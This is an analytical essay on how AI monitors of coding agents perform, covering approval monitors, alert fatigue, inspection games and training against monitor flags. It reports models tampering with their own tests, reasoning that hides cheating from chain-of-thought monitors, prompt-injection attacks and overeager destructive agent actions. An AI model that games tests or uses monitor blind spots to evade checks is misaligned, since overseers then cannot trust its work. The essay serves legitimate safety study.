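Suppose a developer needs ten minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another five. If a real bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 23% sure. If the bug would take ten hours, 2.5% is enough. If the comment concerns a typo that would take five minutes, the formula gives 150%, so the reviewer should stay silent even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct comments that matter only for style.

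The formula differs from the simple threshold rule because it includes the cost of verifying every comment, right or wrong, much like the fee on every bank report in Takáts's model. Trębacz and colleagues don't give values for the three costs, and describe the balance between them as "an opinionated guess". Developers can change that balance through written instructions, which can range from reporting only problems that are certain and critical to sharing as many findings as possible.

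The AI code reviewer's designers let it miss some problems in exchange for higher precision, because they expected developers to stop using a tool that raised too many false alarms. But giving the reviewer access to the whole code base and letting it run code helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure measures whether people act on the comments, which matters more to an operator than whether the comments are correct. It only approximates the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something minor, or change working code because an incorrect comment sounded convincing.

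The reviewer comments on 36% of code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The reviewer might be less accurate on code from an agent built on the same underlying model, or people might care less about revising code they didn't write.

The figures are much less informative about misses. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewer could find, but an earlier AI reviewer had found all of those bugs before people confirmed them, so the test excluded any bug the earlier reviewer had missed. The same selection bias arises when auditors check only flagged cases. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes to code that had passed review, which suggests that the reviewer prevents some bugs, but they give no number.

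### Why a checker used in training can be over-sensitive

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code. For these checks, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues want to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms. They give two main reasons why one checker shouldn't do both jobs.

A false alarm does less harm in training than in use. In training, it lowers the reward for one answer among a great many, and nobody has to read it. In use, it interrupts a developer and makes them less likely to trust the monitor's next comment. If a false alarm in training costs a hundredth as much as one in use, and a miss costs the same in both, the right ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is a hundred times higher in training.

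During training, developers can also give the checker extra information about the task, so it can check precisely whether an answer follows the instructions. A deployed checker has to infer what a programmer intended, often from an incomplete description, so the same strictness produces more mistakes.

This argument works best when false alarms are random. If the checker always objects to one harmless style of code, training will steadily discourage that style. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained too hard against such a checker may become overly cautious or write in a way that frustrates users.

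### Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It must request the user's approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that decides these requests instead of the user. Its decisions are based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage, and it returns a reason if it denies the action.

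In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, which the monitor doesn't check. Of the remaining 720, the monitor approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

In the published tests, which used artificial cases, the monitor denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible deletions. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The prompt injection figure covers three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues often agreed with the monitor's assessment that the missed cases weren't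 serious.

On a third test the monitor caught 96.1% of harmful sessions, but a session counted as caught if the monitor denied any action in it, so a false alarm on a harmless action could count as a hit. A monitor that denied 1% of actions at random would score about 40% on sessions with 50 reviewed actions.

OpenAI doesn't publish a hit rate for real traffic, so the number of harmful actions among the 713 approvals is unknown. Nor does it say how many of the seven denials were correct, so the precision is unknown too. It reports that the monitor approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The false alarm rate would be 0.9% if users were always right, but they approve some harmful actions, which the monitor is right to deny.

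The snapshot rules out some combinations of harm rate and hit rate. If 2% of the 720 reviewed actions had been harmful, a monitor with a 90.3% hit rate would have denied about 13 of the 14 harmful actions, but the monitor denied only seven actions in total. Either fewer than about 1.1% of the reviewed actions were harmful, or the monitor catches a smaller share of real harm than of synthetic harm. An audit of randomly chosen approvals would show which is true, though it might have to cover thousands of them.

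An outside test found Auto-review less effective than OpenAI's own test did. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. The success rate was 19.03% with no approval checks and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the monitor prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic sells a competing product, the attacks differed from those in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's monitor, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how well that monitor works.

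### Both error rates for Claude Code

Anthropic has published both a false alarm rate (0.4%) and a miss rate (17%) for its Claude Code monitor. It measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but the miss rate on only 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but, as with Auto-review, synthetic harm may be easier to catch than real harm.

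In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change hadn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The monitor misjudged how much the user's instruction allowed, so more evidence about the command itself wouldn't have helped.

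At these rates, precision would be 81% if 2% of actions were harmful, but only 17% if one in 1,000 were. Even a very low false alarm rate adds up over a long session. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongly blocked action. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is working. But false alarms alone could produce that figure at the same 0.4% rate if each session had about 26 actions.

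A much harder test produced a very different result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to clean up branches or cancel jobs. The agent took 253 actions:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |

The hit rate was 19.0% and the false alarm rate 19.8%, so a harmful action was no more likely to be blocked than a harmless one. Some misses occurred because Claude Code lets certain actions through without consulting the monitor, including edits to files inside the project. BestHub's figures for the 160 actions that did reach the monitor imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it. But even among those 160, the hit rate was 30% and the false alarm rate 32%.

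The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and an AI judge supplied the labels with some human checking, so many of the errors may be disagreements about what the user had authorised. The result is consistent with the 0.4% false alarm rate on ordinary work, because a monitor can be accurate on average and still give no useful information on the cases where a user most needs help.

### Monitors that read finished sessions

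Google DeepMind has built a prototype monitor that reviews its coding agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people. The monitor has analysed a million tasks, according to *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). Most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, with no sign of hostile intent.

Shah and Flynn list three measures of performance: the share of traffic the monitor covers, the share of misbehaviour it catches and the time until someone responds. They give no values for these measures, none of which directly counts false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would score perfectly on the first two, but response times would eventually rise as reviewers fell behind.

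OpenAI runs a similar monitor on its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team could read in full. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so some of the correct alerts were in effect for planted cases.

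The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of all misbehaviour the monitor catches, because employees report only what they notice, and obvious incidents are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. The alert rate is far below the rates of about 2% that researchers found in public coding sessions. OpenAI may count only more serious behaviour, its agents may behave better, or its monitor may miss a lot. Reading a few thousand random unflagged sessions would help to tell these explanations apart.

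### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Before these monitors existed, coding agents asked for permission for every action outside narrow limits. This was in effect a monitor that flagged everything in a broad category.

Users respond much as Axelsson expected his security officer to. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected six that it had allowed.

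The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits alert fatigue, the tendency to stop examining warnings after too many false ones. The drop could also partly reflect differences between testers, if faster and less careful testers got through more requests.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own data. The experiment also measured only hits, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the monitor would have blocked. Anthropic had measured that separately, on an earlier version.

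Many users switch permission checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow almost anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

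A false alarm can therefore cause a miss later. Suppose a permission system would catch 90% of harmful actions if people read every request. If users bypass it in a quarter of sessions and reject only 13.6% of the dangerous requests in the rest, it catches about 9%. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful actions would protect users far better, provided it raised so few false alarms that they left it on.

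Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the monitor. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample of all sessions.

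Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. The comparison isn't clean, because plans come up less often and contain more to disagree with, but it suggests that users still pay attention when their answer is likely to matter.

Trębacz and colleagues worry that developers will come to treat the absence of comments from the code reviewer as proof that the code is safe. The fewer flags a monitor raises, the more people rely on the absence of a flag. That reliance is justified only if the monitor's miss rate is low, and the miss rate is the figure companies find hardest to measure on real traffic.

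## How the watched model responds to the monitor's payoffs

The running example assumes that 2% of cases are harmful whatever the monitor does. That is reasonable for accidents, but not for misbehaviour that benefits the model. If cheating earns a model reward in training and flags take reward away, the amount of cheating depends on how often the monitor catches it. The best setting for the monitor depends in turn on how much cheating there is.

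### The inspection game

Economists and mathematicians study this problem with the inspection game, which they have applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Suppose a violator gains 1 unit if nobody checks and loses 9 if an inspector catches it, while complying earns nothing. The inspector loses 1 unit by checking a case and gains 50 from catching a violation. The inspector and the potential violator choose at the same time.

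No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the violator complies, and the checks are wasted. If the inspector never checks, the violator goes ahead, and checking becomes worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. When the inspector checks a share *p* of cases, a violation earns (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which is zero at 10%. When a share *q* of cases are violations, a check earns 50*q* − 1, which is zero at 2%. In general:

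checking rate = gain from a violation / (gain from a violation + loss when caught)

violation rate = cost of a check / gain from a catch

The violator's payoffs don't appear in the second formula, so a heavier penalty changes only how often the inspector checks:

| Payoffs | Cases checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 2% |
| Violator loses 19 when caught | 5% | 2% |
| Inspector gains 100 from a catch | 10% | 1% |
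| A check costs 2 | 10% | 4% |

In 100,000 cases, raising the violator's loss to 19 cuts catches from 200 to 100 and increases the violations that get through from 1,800 to 1,900.

*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the dispute that followed and finds that small changes in fines don't affect the violation rate but large ones may, because offenders can switch to a more or less serious violation. Suppose offenders can choose between a minor and a major violation. The minor one gains the offender 0.5 units, or loses 12 if caught, and catching it is worth 25 to the inspector. It is worthwhile only if the inspector checks fewer than 4% of cases. When the loss for a major violation is 9 or 19, the inspector checks more than that, so nobody commits minor ones. When the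 loss is 29, a checking rate of 3.3% is enough to deter major violations. The inspector then checks 4% of cases, and offenders commit minor violations in 4% of cases instead of major ones in 2%.

### Committing to an audit rate

Other economists objected that the police usually announce a policy and stick to it. Suppose the designer of an audit commits to checking 10.1% of cases at random, whatever the checks find. The violator would then lose 0.01 units on average per violation, and so complies, and violations fall from 2% to zero. If catching a violation prevents 50 units of harm, the designer's average loss falls from 1 unit per case to about 0.1.

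Penalties also regain their usual effect. With a committed rate of 7%, a violation is worthwhile if the loss is 9 but not if it is 19. The 500 daily audits in the running example cover only 0.5% of cases, so alone they would deter a violation only if the loss were at least 199 times the gain.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that an inspector who can commit should choose the same checking rate as in the original equilibrium. The other side then complies instead of choosing at random. He also studies an inspector with a fixed number of visible inspections to spread over several periods. With one inspection for two periods and the payoffs above, the inspector should use it in the first period with a probability of 1 in 11. The other side complies in the first period, and violates in the second only if the inspection is already gone. An audit budget that visibly runs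 out therefore leaves a period with no deterrence at all.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea to many possible targets, such as patient records that hospital employees might open without good reason. The hospital commits to an audit probability for each target and to a level of punishment. Heavy fines also hurt the hospital by creating a fearful workplace. Blocki and colleagues point out that commitment gives the hospital a better result than any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and that the policy works even if employees know it. More tempting targets need more audits. If a violation gains an employee 3 units instead of 1, and the loss when caught is still 9, the audit rate needed to deter it rises from 10% to 25%. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds auditors who can each check only some of the targets.

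*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a lender whose applicants can misreport their assets or earn a real credential. In its example, misreporting takes 0.2 units of effort, the credential takes 0.6, and the penalty for being caught is 2 units. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, the effort of misreporting plus the expected penalty is 0.3, so the applicant misreports. If it detects 40%, the total is 1.0, and the same applicant earns the credential. More auditing isn't always better, though, because audits also lead to false accusations against innocent people.

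Once the audit rate is just high enough to deter false reports, raising it further only increases the number of honest applicants who are accused, and at some point they stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits. A planner who counts that harm would choose milder penalties and more audits. If the temptation to report falsely grows, the planner should audit more often and keep the penalty the same.

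### Is a trained monitor committed?

A trained monitor with fixed weights keeps flagging the same behaviour until its operator changes it, which the operator can do by moving its threshold, rewriting its prompt or retraining it on recent cases. The fixed weights therefore don't commit the operator to a flagging policy. An operator who makes such changes whenever the base rate changes is playing the simultaneous game.

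Suppose the operator has a cost ratio of 20 and resets the running example's monitor according to the threshold rule. Flagging suspicious cases is worthwhile only while more than about 0.55% of cases are harmful. If deterrence pushes the share below that, the monitor stops flagging, and the watched model gains from misbehaving again. The share of harmful cases would therefore settle near 0.55%, or swing around it, however severe the penalty on the watched model. With a cost ratio of 50, it would settle near 0.22%. The monitor's payoffs would determine the base rate, as the inspector's do in the game.

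The threshold rule fails here because it treats each case separately and ignores the effect of a flag on later behaviour. A committed operator would keep the monitor running at a base rate of 0.1%, although more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. That is hard to defend to whoever pays for the audits, because a monitor that deters misbehaviour looks the same as one that never had any to find. A formal commitment may not be necessary, though. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that an inspector who takes the future into account can do as well as one who can commit, at least against a changing population of offenders who don't plan ahead.

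The watched model also has to respond to the audit rate, but a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its flags. It might reason about monitoring described in its instructions. Otherwise, the base rate changes only if the developer trains a new version and the flags affect that training.

### Flags as penalties in training

A developer can subtract a penalty *P* from the watched model's reward whenever the monitor flags its behaviour. If misbehaviour earns an extra reward *G*, then with *h* and *f* as the hit rate and false alarm rate, the average effects on reward are:

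harmful behaviour: *G* − *h* × *P*

harmless behaviour: −*f* × *P*

Misses let harmful behaviour keep its extra reward, and false alarms take reward away from harmless behaviour. Training favours the harmless behaviour only if:

*P* × (*h* − *f*) > *G*

For the monitor in the running example, the penalty must be at least 1.25 times the gain. If a monitor collapses into flagging everything, *h* − *f* is zero and no penalty is large enough, because the watched model loses the same amount whether its behaviour is harmful or harmless. The monitor's flags then carry no information and don't deter harmful behaviour.

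The same difference appears in research on unreliable rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. Their model predicts that wrong answers die out if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong answers more often. In the first case, a worse checker slows training but doesn't change where it ends. They confirmed the turning point by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the checker.

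Suppose the reward is one point for every answer that the monitor doesn't flag. By their formula for the late stage of training, training against a monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 75% false alarm rate, like Gemini's on specification gaming, would take almost six times as many steps to reach the same low level of misbehaviour as training against the monitor in the running example.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training tolerates a lot of random error. When both kinds of error had a rate of 5%, the best average score on unit tests during training was 0.892. The score was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the reward a coin flip. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

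All these results assume that a monitor's errors are random. Real monitors repeat the same mistakes, and training can move the watched model towards behavior they miss.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can penalise a flagged answer or discard it so that it has no effect on training. *Steering RL Training* compares the two methods on the small model Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 992 programming problems, in an environment with a flaw that let the model interfere with the tests of its own code. Before training, the model interfered with the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps without intervention, it cheated in 79% of answers to new problems.

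They then repeated the training with several monitors, running each combination three times. One monitor was always correct. Two others gave the same verdicts, but with enough reversed to make one 90% accurate and the other 70%. A fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, and a fifth was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge.

With the perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. Discarding was slightly worse because it removes the reward for cheating without discouraging any behavior. Correct answers that also tampered with the tests didn't count as cheating, so they stayed in the training data and tampering became more common.

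The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded answers and in only one of the runs that penalised them. Under both methods, a cheating answer that the monitor misses keeps its full reward, but penalties also train the model against the cheating that the monitor catches. Discarding answers also shrinks the training data. If 200 of 256 answers involve cheating and the monitor removes 90% of those and 10% of the rest, about 70 answers remain, including 20 that involve cheating and keep their full reward.

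Penalizing flagged answers hurt useful learning more than discarding them did. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor raises a false alarm, discarding only wastes the answer, but a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever harmless code the answer contained.

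The one penalty run that failed badly used the 90% accurate monitor, and the size of the penalty helps to explain why. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, a wrong one 0.5 for its format, and a successful cheat 3.5. The penalty was 3. Counting false alarms as well as misses, the average rewards are:

| Penalty | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

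With a penalty of 3, cheating earned more reward on average than failing honestly, so training favoured cheating on problems the model couldn't solve. The rule above gives a minimum penalty of 3 / (0.9 − 0.1), or 3.75, for the 90% accurate monitor and 7.5 for the 70% accurate one. Yet none of the three runs with the 70% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3 went above 20% cheating. A penalty below the minimum rewards cheating more than honest failure once the model has found how to cheat, but the model may not find it within 200 steps. Three runs per setting are too few to measure how often it does.

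Overall accuracy predicted poorly which monitor would work. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it kept cheating at 0%, compared with an average of 15% for the 90% accurate monitor. The Claude judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, though they considerably reduced the model's programming ability. Two of the three runs that instead discarded the answers it flagged ended in cheating.

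### Misbehaviour that the monitor no longer catches

A monitor's hit rate can fall during the watched model's training even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose the monitor catches one kind of cheating 99% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, and the first kind makes up 90% of the model's cheating. The overall hit rate is then about 90%. If cheating earns 3 points and a flag subtracts 4, the first kind loses about 1 point on average and the second gains 2.6. Training removes the first kind and leaves the second, so the hit rate falls towards 10%.

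In the benchmark, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 points over the runs in which the model learned to cheat. There were few such runs, and the researchers couldn't establish the cause. OpenAI's 2025 experiment had given clearer evidence that penalising flagged reasoning can lead a model to hide its cheating, and the company advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought. If the reasoning is unfit for users to see, a separate model can summarise it for them.

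Some researchers want to extend that advice to every kind of monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* disagrees, arguing that all alignment training already rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, such as the judgement of a person who reads the output. On this view, developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to keep for testing, because a measure is much more useful as a test if training has never used it. The essay tentatively favours training on some monitors, if they are strong and varied enough, and accepts that this also rewards misbehaviour the monitors can't detect. Catching violations deters them in the inspection game, but penalising flags during training can also make a monitor worse at catching misbehaviour, so a developer who does this needs at least one monitor that takes no part in training.

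### When the reward alone is to blame

Keeping monitors out of training doesn't fully protect them. Yan and Hewitt trained models without a monitor and found that a badly specified reward was enough to make the models' reasoning uninformative (*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, October 2026).

Yan and Hewitt used three models and three tasks. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing some of the tests but not all. For each combination of model and task, they also trained a control model on the correct reward. The models trained on the flawed reward violated the task's intent in 87% of answers on average, compared with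 5% for the controls.

A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna then read the prompt and chain of thought and flagged only 18% of the violations on average. The models mostly reasoned about the task as the prompt described it, while their outputs followed the reward. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something that predicted the output. On the response-scoring task, it caught no more violations than the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted it, didn't generally make the violations easier to detect.

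The 18% would probably be higher for a monitor that also read the outputs, since the number of words in an answer is easy to check. The rewards were also more perverse than most rewards that are set badly by accident. Still, the result shows that reasoning can stop being informative even when nobody penalises it.

Yan and Hewitt partly repaired the damage by having another language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained each model again, giving it that description for half of its attempts, so that it learned to mention the reward's real target in its reasoning. The monitor's hit rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the models still violated the intent in 79% of answers. The method also caused more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the task of scoring responses.

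A fall in flags can therefore mean either that the watched model is behaving better or that the monitor is missing more. Suppose the hit rate in the running example dropped from 90% to 18% while the model behaved as badly as before. The monitor's daily hits would fall from 1,800 to 360, and an operator who looked only at flags would conclude that misbehaviour had fallen by 80%. Random audits of unflagged cases would reveal the mistake, because about one in 55 would be harmful instead of one in 440.
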